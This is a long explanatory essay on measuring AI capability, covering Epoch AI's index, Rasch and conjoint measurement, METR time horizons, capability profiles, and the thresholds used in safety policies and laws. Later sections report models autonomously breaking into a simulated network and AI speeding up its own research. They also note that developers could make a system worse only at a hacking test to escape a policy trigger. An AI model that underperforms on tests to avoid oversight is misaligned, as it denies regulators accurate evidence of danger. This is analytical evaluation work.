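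A more serious weakness is the assumption that all benchmarks have curves of the same shape, apart from position and slope. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions have a difficulty of 130, the other half have a difficulty of 160, and every question has a slope of 0.3. A system that improves from 140 to 150 answers nearly all the easy questions and fails nearly all the hard ones throughout, so its score rises only from 48% to 52%. Researchers who fitted a single logistic curve to this benchmark, passing through 25% at 130 and 75% at 160, would estimate the 10-point gain as about 2.5 points. Researchers can test this assumption by comparing the scores with the fitted curves to look for such plateaus.

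The second reason is that developers design new benchmarks to separate the systems people are currently comparing, since that makes the benchmarks most useful. In Epoch AI's data, benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. The formula allows for steeper slopes, so they do not create false progress by themselves, but underestimating a slope does. If a benchmark's true slope is 0.21 and the fit puts it at 0.14, a rise in score from 20% to 80% will look like a gain of 20 points instead of 13. Epoch AI's method assumes that slopes tend to resemble one another, which pulls the estimates for benchmarks with few scores toward a typical value.

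Newer benchmarks also concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, skills that companies have trained recent systems in. Changing the mix of benchmarks can therefore make progress across the same systems look faster. The mix can also affect comparisons between top systems. On Epoch AI's separate indexes, GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167.

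The third reason holds even without the first two. Suppose a job has 20 steps and is worthless unless all of them succeed, and a system's success at one step doesn't affect its chance of success at another. Raising its success rate per step from 50% to 80% is a gain of 1.4 units of log odds, and it raises the share of finished jobs from almost zero to 1%. Raising the rate from 80% to 95% is a gain of 1.6 units, and the share rises to 36%. These gains are nearly equal on a scale of test performance, but only the second makes the system useful for the job.

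*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six systems on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two systems at the top of its index. The result shows that a record score on the index is weak evidence of how close a system is to a particular practical goal, but not that the index has the wrong intervals.

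### Getting equal steps from test results

Measurement theorists answer the complaint about curves by pointing out that, under some conditions, test results can show that two gains in ability are equal.

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest version in 1960. In the Rasch model, every question has the same slope:

log odds (correct answer) = ability − difficulty

The Bradley–Terry formula can treat a test question as the opponent. If system A is rated one unit above system B, A's odds of answering correctly are 2.7 times B's on every question, easy or hard. The comparison between A and B therefore does not depend on which questions the tester picks.

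On Epoch AI's index, the same gain in points multiplies the odds of success by different factors on different benchmarks, because the index includes benchmarks with different slopes. A 10-point gain multiplies the odds by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI. Still, if one gap is twice as large as another in log odds on one benchmark, it is twice as large on all of them. Epoch AI could make the factors similar by using only benchmarks with similar slopes, but it would have to discard much of its data.

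Rasch's model still assumes a logistic curve. In 1964, R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed how to avoid this assumption with conjoint measurement, a theory that uses only the order of the results. Suppose system B does exactly as well on a hard test as system A does on a medium one, and system C does exactly as well on the hard test as B does on the medium one. The steps from A to B and from B to C each offset the same increase in difficulty, so they must be equal if capability and the easiness of a test add together.

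Luce and Tukey proved that when the order of the results meets certain conditions, capability and difficulty do add in this way, and both have interval scales. The conditions can fail even when every test ranks the systems identically, as in this example:

| | Hard test | Medium test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 55% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| C | 60% | 70% | 90% |

A does better on the medium test than B does on the hard one, so moving from the hard test to the medium one is worth more than the step from A to B. B does better on the easy test than C does on the medium one, so moving from the medium test to the easy one is worth more than the step from B to C. Together, these imply that A should do better on the easy test than C does on the hard one. But A scores 55% and C scores 60%, so we can't assign numbers to the systems and tests whose sums put these results in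 the right order. The results violate a condition that Luce and Tukey called double cancellation.

Conjoint measurement in its basic form requires tests to have the same order of difficulty for every system, and Epoch AI's benchmarks do not meet this condition. A system rated 140 on Epoch's index is expected to score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while one rated 150 is expected to score 59% and 72%. The harder test is ARC-AGI at 140 and WeirdML at 150, so basic conjoint measurement cannot justify the index as it stands.

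The Australian psychologist Joel Michell doubts that a good fit to Rasch's model is enough to show that equal steps on a scale are equal amounts of ability. Michell argues that whether a mental ability has a quantitative structure is an empirical question, and that psychologists have mostly assumed that it does. One of Michell's objections is that the intervals in Rasch's model depend on random error. If every test taker correctly answered all the questions below a certain level of difficulty and none above it, the results would show only an order. Removing random error from a test would therefore remove the information about intervals, whereas a thermometer with less error measures intervals better.

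AI systems are much easier to test for this than people. Researchers can give a system the same question a thousand times without it remembering earlier attempts, and they can build tests that get harder in controlled steps. They could look for violations of double cancellation larger than chance would produce. If a set of benchmarks passed, there would be good reason to treat its scores as an interval scale, but only for the ability to do those benchmarks. Useful work might still not rise in proportion to the scores.

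### METR's time horizon

METR uses a unit that needs less explanation, the time horizon. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes 50% of the time. The system may need far less time than the person.

To estimate it, METR times people on a large set of tasks, most of them in software, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. It then fits a curve to each system's results:

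chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* is a slope. If *h* is 4 hours and *β* is 1, the system has an 80% chance of succeeding at a one-hour task, 50% at a four-hour task and 33% at an eight-hour task. Epoch AI uses the same S-shaped curve, with the logarithm of *h* as capability and the logarithm of *t* as difficulty.

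A 50% success rate is too low for many jobs, but higher rates are harder to measure. In this example, the system would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person less than two and a half minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few faulty ones could distort the result.

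A system that solves half the tasks of a given length does not necessarily have a 50% chance on each one. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR researcher, describes how Claude Opus 4.6 did on 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

METR has had trouble finding tasks long enough for the newest systems. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but the best systems could already do most of them. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had added harder tasks with checkable answers in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and public systems reached horizons of up to 27 hours on them. The figure in March 2025 was about one hour. They estimated that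 the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold each year.

These figures depend on the kinds of task METR uses and on how the work is scored. In a 2025 comparison, METR found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, although both were growing at similar rates. METR also found that success rates drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

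The November update also included tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked systems to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks therefore does not imply the same horizon on research.

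A common objection is that long tasks differ from short ones in kind as well as length. A week of work may require planning, keeping track of earlier decisions and noticing that an approach has failed, while a five-minute task may require none of these. If so, moving from one hour to two could require a different sort of improvement than moving from 20 hours to 40. The METR researcher's essay provides some evidence that length is not the only thing that matters. AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, with imperfect results, although each would take a person weeks or months, much longer than the agents' measured horizons. The essay describes these tasks as very well specified, which may explain why length was less of an obstacle.

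The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its contracted testers on some tasks that came up in maintaining METR's code. If experts were ten times as fast on every task, using their times would shrink all horizons by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. If their advantage were greater on long tasks, the doubling time would change as well.

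### The same progress on three scales

Time has a true zero, so it makes sense to call one horizon twice as long as another, but the system with the longer horizon is not necessarily twice as capable. METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6, though estimates that high are very uncertain. If each additional minute represented an equal gain in capability, this upgrade would be a bigger advance than all the progress up to and including Opus 4.5. On Epoch AI's index, the same upgrade adds 5 points, compared with 54 points between LLaMA-7B and Opus 4.5.

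When the index launched, Epoch AI found that 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. The next table uses that rate to describe an imaginary series of systems in three ways. The last column also assumes, as the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025, that a system has the same chance of making a fatal error in each hour's worth of human work.

| Time horizon | Points gained since the first system | Chance of failure per hour of work |
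|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 5 | 29% |
| 4 hours | 10 | 16% |
| 8 hours | 15 | 8% |
| 16 hours | 20 | 4% |
| 32 hours | 25 | 2% |

If the systems come out at regular intervals, the time horizon grows exponentially, the index rises in a straight line, and the failure rate falls by less each time. A chart could accurately show the same progress as accelerating, steady or slowing down, depending on which quantity it plots. Hours suit someone deciding how much work to hand over at once, and failure rates suit someone who has to pay for each mistake.

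"Exponential" can therefore mean different things depending on the scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the logarithm of METR's horizons before fitting any trend, so an ordinary exponential increase in hours appears as a straight line and does not count as acceleration. An exponential curve on that logarithmic scale would mean double-exponential growth in hours, with a shrinking doubling time.

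### Which claims about acceleration survive

A change of scale can make a gradual acceleration disappear. Exponential growth, for example, becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. But a smooth change of scale can't remove a sudden acceleration. If the pace of progress doubles overnight, the systems released just before and just after the change are at almost the same level, so any smooth conversion stretches or shrinks their gains by almost the same factor, and the pace still doubles at that moment.

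Epoch AI's 2026 report looked for acceleration in four measures. It fitted several curves to the early data and compared how well they predicted later results. The logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and Epoch's main index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit used two lines, one for systems trained to reason at length before answering and one for the rest, with the reasoning systems improving two to three times as fast. In the September data, reasoning systems gained 14 points a year and the others gained 6. But curves that bend upward more gradually also predicted well, so the data do not establish that the change was sudden.

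An index built from WeirdML alone showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained their systems for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning systems appeared, which makes a change hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes training easier, so the finding may not extend to other work.

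A sudden bend in a trend can also come from the scale. The last record-setting system that Epoch AI classifies as non-reasoning scored 137.6, and the first reasoning system scored 136.6, so the two trends cover almost entirely separate parts of the scale. If the index exaggerated gains above about 137, perhaps because scores there depend mostly on newer benchmarks, reasoning systems would seem to improve faster even if they did not.

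Agreement between the index and METR's horizon only partly rules out the possibility that the acceleration is an artifact of how the scales were built. METR's earlier task set also combined a group of very short tasks with a group of longer ones, and the trend steepened at around the level where the two groups meet. The earlier Epoch AI analysis found a 90% acceleration on the index in April 2024, but a 40% acceleration in METR's horizon in October 2024. If both measured the same capability on an interval scale, the size of the acceleration should match, apart from estimation error.

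The question of whether equal steps mean equal gains matters for the claim that AI is now speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's research from the inside, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range about 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this conclusion partly on progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

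"Twice as fast" is meaningful only on an interval scale. If the index overstated the newest gains by 50%, a measured doubling in speed would be a real increase of only a third. METR's range includes that figure, but if the distortion were larger, there might be no real acceleration at all. If the index instead understated the newest gains, the real acceleration would be greater than measured. This matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for progress twice as fast as before, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

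Other measures of progress avoid the problem by comparing systems at the same level. By Epoch AI's central estimates, the Chinese system Kimi K3 passed the level of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 about four months after GPT-5.4 came out, though the two systems' ranges overlap. That lag would be the same on any scale that kept the systems in order. The computing power needed to reach a given level is another such measure. Ho and colleagues estimated that it falls by a factor of about six each year. Their estimate used the index's intervals, but the quantity itself is a ratio of two amounts of computing power, and computing power has a true zero.

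## Profiles and task-specific ratings in place of one number

Even a single score on a perfect interval scale would not show whether a system is better at law than at arithmetic. Alternatives include a capability profile, which scores each ability separately and gives no total, and a rating for one particular prompt or job. Both use information about the task as well as the system, unlike multidimensional Elo, whose extra numbers only describe how competitors match up against one another.

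### Measuring what a task demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues began by writing 18 rubrics for what tasks demand, each with levels from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, five cover branches of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. A well-known psychological test asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. This question might be level 4 for understanding minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

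OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, the levels it assigned had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with levels that five people had agreed on. A 19th number measures how hard each answer is to guess.

A system's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Zhou and colleagues estimate it by taking the questions whose demand on that scale is at least as high as on any other, then fitting an S-shaped curve to the system's success rate at each level. Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of the relevant natural science questions correctly and has an ability of 4.3 on that scale. Repeating the test's level-5 questions 500 times would lower the percentage to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. Unlike an Elo rating or a score on Epoch AI's index, the ability also doesn't depend on which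 other systems took the test.

The researchers trained a separate statistical model for each of 15 systems to predict, from a question's 19 numbers, the chance that the system will answer correctly. They compared these models with a method based on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, and with a language model they trained to predict success from the question's text. The table gives the probability that a question the system gets right receives a higher prediction than one it gets wrong.

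| Basis of the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Language model reading the question | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| System's average accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Predictions from demand levels were no more accurate than the language model's on familiar tasks, but they were more accurate on unfamiliar ones. On new benchmarks, their probabilities differed from actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the language model's. Prediction accuracy fell most for reasoning systems. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest system tested, it dropped from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. This was partly because few of the questions were hard enough to challenge o1, and today's systems would need even harder ones.

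These results do not establish that systems need 18 separate scores. In the supplement to the version published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) report that six of the 19 numbers predicted results on new benchmarks almost as well as all of them (0.742 compared with 0.747). The main predictor is also trained directly on demand levels and does not use the ability profile. To test the profile, the researchers used a simple formula that compares each ability with the matching demand, turns each gap into a probability, and averages these probabilities. It scored 0.76, well above chance but below the 0.84 that the trained predictor reached on familiar tasks.

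Later work uses the scales for other purposes. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) builds on them to measure propensities, or what a system tends to do. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) asks experts in a job how much each ability matters for it, then uses their answers to weight a system's profile. This again produces a single number, but a separate one for each task, with weights tied to a specific purpose.

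### Ten human abilities and one total

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, based their profile on human testing. They define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The abilities in the profile come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which incorporates John Carroll's hierarchy. One version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities (*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, 2026). Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and smell, and defined ten abilities from the rest, each worth 10 points.

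| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled, although three of the ten scores did not change, including one that stayed at zero. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could score 9 points for speed but be unable to retain anything new, and doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects that adding the scores lets strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another.

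Only a system with full marks for every ability can total 100 points. Below that, very different systems can have the same total. A score of 90 could mean slight weaknesses everywhere, or perfect scores on nine abilities and no long-term memory.

Punishing weaknesses more heavily creates a different problem. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero because it scored 0 for storing memories. If that score rose to 1, the geometric mean would jump to 49% of the maximum, while the ordinary total would rise by one point. Testing how well such rules predict success can help people choose between them. Zhou and colleagues' formula scored 0.741 with an ordinary average, 0.738 with a geometric mean, and 0.757 with a compromise between the two. These differences are small and concern success on individual questions, not general intelligence.

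Human abilities may not be the best divisions for predicting what AI systems can do, though they are a natural choice for a definition that compares AI with people. Psychologists derived them from correlations among people's scores, and AI systems' scores need not correlate in the same way. Studies of benchmarks have found between one and eight factors. Zhou and colleagues consider working memory and processing speed "not very insightful" for AI, but the two make up a fifth of Hendrycks and colleagues' total.

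A test designed for people can also measure a different ability in a machine. Reynolds notes that many systems cannot store new memories but compensate with very long inputs or outside search tools. Such a system could recall a story by looking it up again, which would not show that it had learned anything. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) have since proposed their own taxonomy of ten faculties, based on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as psychology, and a protocol for testing systems on them.

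### Ratings for a single prompt

A tester can also rate systems on each prompt without naming any abilities. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, trained a language model to read a prompt and return a Bradley–Terry rating for each of 130 systems on that prompt. The language model is never given the systems' answers; it learned from up to 1.5 million Arena votes which systems people tend to prefer on which kinds of prompt.

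Sorting the votes by subject and fitting separate ratings would be simpler, but it requires many more votes. Only 0.6% of Arena's prompts involved SQL, a language for querying databases. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable ranking takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so a ranking for SQL would require between 500,000 and 830,000 votes across all subjects. Their method can also learn from related prompts. Its average predictions over 100 to 250 prompts in Chinese or on mathematics came close to the ratings for the whole category. But both categories are large, so this does not show how well the method works for rare subjects such as SQL.

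The researchers tested the method on 41,507 votes kept out of training. Switching from average ratings to prompt-specific ones improved the predictions several times as much as switching from coin tosses to average ratings. This helps explain why Tang and colleagues found that eight numbers per system predicted Arena votes no better than one. Their methods did not use the prompt, and knowing that a system is good at mathematics does little to help predict a vote without knowing whether the question is about mathematics.

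Frick and colleagues also built a router, which sends each prompt to the system with the highest rating for it, and entered it on Arena in January 2025. Their best version scored 1,389 points, while the best single system available to it, a version of Google's Gemini, scored 1,364. A lead of 25 points means winning about 54% of votes. The best of the four versions' scores may be partly luck, but all four versions beat Gemini. When the router's weakest category is compared with Gemini's weakest, the router led by 51 points, so it helped most by avoiding systems' weak spots.

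On LiveBench, which has questions with definite answers, the largest version also beat every individual system in its pool, so the benefit extends beyond pleasing Arena's voters. But the method can't rate a new system until that system has received votes and the language model has been trained further. Prompt-specific ratings can also be imprecise, as the wide margins of error in Avelar Menendez and colleagues' 2026 study showed.

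### The cost of more numbers

If a system answers about half of 1,000 test questions correctly, its overall score has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If the questions are split equally among ten abilities, each ability's score depends on only 100 questions and has a standard error of 5 points. Making all ten scores as precise as the overall one would take 10,000 questions.

Dividing a profile into more abilities leaves fewer questions to measure each one. In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) divided mathematics into 35 abilities and tested 41 systems on three benchmarks. Only 19 of the abilities had more than ten questions in every benchmark, and estimates based on fewer than ten were unreliable. *SkillEval* (2026) estimates a new system's profile from a small number of answers. After 100 answers, its measure of profile agreement was only 0.53 when the questions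 were carefully chosen and 0.45 when they were random.

More scores also give companies more chances to find a flattering one. If two systems are equally good at all ten abilities, measurement error alone gives the first a 99.9% chance of scoring higher on at least one. With standard errors of 5 points, its largest lead will average about 11 points, and its maker could truthfully advertise that lead. Fixing the abilities in advance offers some protection. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says the ten-ability definition of AGI prevents a system from qualifying on a favorable subset. But this works only because the definition requires all ten, and a company can still publicize its best score.

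A noisy score for one ability can be a worse guide to that ability than the overall average. In the earlier example of range restriction, each system's score on a test was the sum of a general ability and a specific one. The next table adds a standard error of 5 points to each of the ten scores, one of which is for coding.

| Share of the variation in true coding ability explained by | All systems | Leading systems |
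|---|---|---|
| The coding score | 81% | 34% |
| The average of all ten scores | 90% | 25% |

Across all systems, the average score predicts coding ability better than the coding score does, because systems differ mostly in general ability and the average contains less error. Among leading systems, the coding score is the better predictor, but still a poor one. Separate scores are therefore most useful for comparing leading systems, though this comparison also requires the most data.

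Choosing questions more carefully can reduce the number needed. Zhou and colleagues removed most of the questions whose demands nearly matched those of other questions, and got almost identical profiles from the remaining 6,179. *Scales++* (2025) uses the demand scales to select smaller sets of test questions.

### Which predicts unseen tasks better?

A profile is worth the extra effort if it predicts results on unseen tasks better than a single score from the same data. A fair comparison has to combine the single score with information about the questions, because average accuracy alone assigns every question the same chance of success and so cannot predict which ones a system will get right. A model that gives each system one ability and each question its own difficulty, such as the Rasch model, predicts much better. A profile then has an advantage only if questions that are relatively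 hard for one system are relatively easy for another.

Several studies have compared profiles with weaker methods of prediction. Zhang and colleagues' mathematical profiles predicted answers on other benchmarks with an accuracy of 0.77 to 0.86, well above what they call "trivial baselines." *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) tested AI agents in social situations and found that profiles predicted new scores better than each agent's average did. Neither comparison shows that a profile would predict better than a single ability rating combined with good estimates of difficulty.

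A single ability score can be enough in a narrow field. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) gives each coding agent one score, the sum of a number for its language model and a number for its scaffold, the software that lets the model carry out tasks. These numbers, together with features of the tasks, predicted the results of new model-scaffold pairings almost as well as the method's theoretical best.

*LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (Shang, Tang and He, 2026) makes a fairer comparison, across 11 sets of questions, between a statistical model with several abilities per system and a Rasch-style one. Both had to predict from the text of each question. Having several abilities consistently helped to predict which systems would answer a given question correctly. However, the paper reports the 90th percentile of accuracy across questions, which can rise just because accuracy varies more, even if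 the average stays the same.

They also trained the statistical model on one set of questions and tested it on another. It often still predicted which systems would do better, but its predictions of which questions a given system would get right were close to chance. Shang and colleagues therefore warn against substituting such predictions for direct testing on representative tasks.

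## Capability thresholds in safety policies

Relying on the wrong rating may lead a buyer to overpay for an assistant, but in a safety policy it may leave a dangerous system without safeguards or subject a harmless one to months of review. AI companies and governments have been writing capability thresholds since 2023. Many of these thresholds name one dangerous skill, and so use one line of a capability profile. Others use a general quantity, such as the computing power used in training, and work only as well as that quantity tracks the danger.

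### Triggers tied to one danger

Leading companies' policies mostly name particular dangers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has two levels. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a system rated "High", which could make existing routes to severe harm easier. It also requires safeguards during development for a system rated "Critical", which could open up new routes. For cyberattacks, High includes automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

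The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" for cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, AI research, and help with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic (2026) released the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February, with thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, opportunities to commit sabotage, and automated research. The policy separates what the company plans to do at each threshold from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to take alone.

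Few of these thresholds are scores, so a company has to decide which test results show that a system would give a novice meaningful help with a weapon. Two companies could reach different decisions from similar results, but the tests at least concern the skill that the policy addresses.

AI research is the exception, because all three companies define its dangers partly by the overall pace of AI progress. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement covers a system that, for several months, produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind's policy refers to AI progress speeding up substantially over historical rates. Anthropic's has a threshold for progress at twice the earlier pace. To apply any of these definitions, a company needs a measure of general capability on which equal steps mean equal gains.

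### Triggers tied to a general quantity

Laws rely more on general measures. Under the EU AI Act, makers of general-purpose systems with "systemic risk" have extra duties to test the systems, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the systems from theft. Under Article 51, a system qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities," which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced systems. The Act presumes that a system has them if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, though the company can argue for an exception.

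The European Commission can also designate a system below that threshold. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider: the number of parameters, the training data, the computing power, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, and the number of users. Having at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as a sign of large impact. The list includes biological sequences as a type of input or output, but it does not include any specific danger, such as biological weapons or hacking.

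California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that includes their own thresholds for capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe. The law therefore uses general criteria to decide which developers must set thresholds for specific capabilities.

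Some bills in the US Congress also use general triggers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, uses the same 10^26 threshold. A newer discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Such a limit would need a measure of general progress, as the companies' thresholds for AI research do.

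| Policy or law | Dangers it names | General quantities it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage, automated research | Pace of AI progress |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-improvement | Pace of AI progress |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research | Pace of AI progress |
| EU AI Act | None in the trigger | Training compute, overall capability, number of users |
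| SB 53 | None in the trigger, but developers must set their own thresholds | Training compute, company revenue |

Computing power is useful as a trigger because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, when there is no system to test yet. Computing power also has a true zero and a clear unit, which no capability index has.

However, a fixed amount of computing power buys more capability every year. Ho and colleagues estimate that the amount needed to reach a given level falls by a factor of about six annually. At that rate, a developer with 10^25 operations can match what took 10^26 about 15 months earlier. A system just under California's threshold today may be far more capable than one that was just over it two years ago. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, by contrast, compares a system with the most advanced ones, so the bar rises as they improve,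 even if the older level of capability was already dangerous.

### How often a general trigger is wrong

The size of the error depends on how closely general capability and the dangerous skill are correlated. Suppose the correlation is 0.9, which is high, and both follow a bell curve across systems. If both are measured in standard deviations above the average system, a system's dangerous skill will typically be 0.9 times its general capability. Systems with the same general capability will still differ in the skill, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44.

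Suppose also that the danger begins at 1.5 on the skill. A system at 1.0 on general capability will typically be at 0.9 on the skill, 0.6 below the danger line. That gap is about 1.4 times the standard deviation of 0.44, so if skill levels follow a bell curve, about 8% of such systems will be past the danger line.

| General capability | Typical dangerous skill | Chance of exceeding 1.5 on the skill |
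|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1% |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 8% |
| 1.5 | 1.35 | 37% |
| 2.0 | 1.80 | 75% |
| 2.5 | 2.25 | 96% |

A regulator that set the trigger at 1.5 on general capability, to match the danger line, would miss about a third of the dangerous systems, and about a third of the systems it flagged would not be dangerous. Lowering the trigger to 0.54 would reduce the share of dangerous systems missed to about 1%, but it would flag 29% of all systems, and more than three-quarters of those would be harmless in this respect.

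Both kinds of error grow as the correlation falls. At 0.7, the system at 1.0 has a 13% chance of being dangerous, and the system at 2.0 has only a 44% chance. A weak correlation is easier to tolerate if the trigger only starts a closer examination. A few weeks of unnecessary testing does much less harm than an unnecessary ban, so a regulator can set a low trigger for tests and use the results to decide whether to impose a ban.

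The table also assumes that developers don't train specifically for or against the skill. If training raises the skill by half a standard deviation but leaves the system's general capability at 1.0, the system has a 41% chance of being dangerous. If training instead lowers the skill by the same amount, the chance is 0.6%. If half of all developers raised the skill this way and half lowered it, the correlation between general capability and the skill across systems would drop from 0.9 to about 0.8.

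Developers are likely to respond to whatever measure triggers a policy's duties. If the duties apply to systems that score high on a hacking test, a company can avoid them by making its system worse at hacking, which is presumably the policy's aim, or by making it worse only at the test. A trigger based on computing power gives companies no incentive to remove a dangerous skill.

### How closely hazardous skills follow general capability

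Ren, Basart and colleagues measured this kind of correlation in *Safetywashing* (2024). They used the first principal component of systems' scores on standard benchmarks as a single capability score, and compared it with scores on benchmarks described as tests of safety. Many of these mostly measured general capability, so a company could present ordinary progress as progress in safety. More capable systems also tended to have more hazardous knowledge, as measured by WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

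That correlation supports using a general trigger, but it came from systems whose developers had mostly not tried to remove the knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), who created the questions, tried to remove it in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Their method cut one small system's score on the biology questions from 64% to 31%, where guessing would give 25%. Its score on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58% to 57%, so a general trigger based on MMLU would not have distinguished the two versions.

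Hacking seems harder to separate from general ability. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its system Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the system's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous version had scored 33%, so the removal took away 9.5 of the 57.5 points the system would otherwise have gained, or about a quarter of the gain when measured in log odds. Much of hacking is ordinary programming and troubleshooting, which Moonshot had good reason to keep improving.

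This is one test of one system, but it suggests that a developer can't count on removing a dangerous skill by leaving material that names it out of the training data. Because Moonshot has published K3.1 Pro's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), other people can also train it further on the omitted material.

Even if dangerous abilities closely tracked general capability, a regulator would still not know where to set the threshold. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that the two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network without help in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded. The conditions favored the models, since nobody was defending the network, their safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

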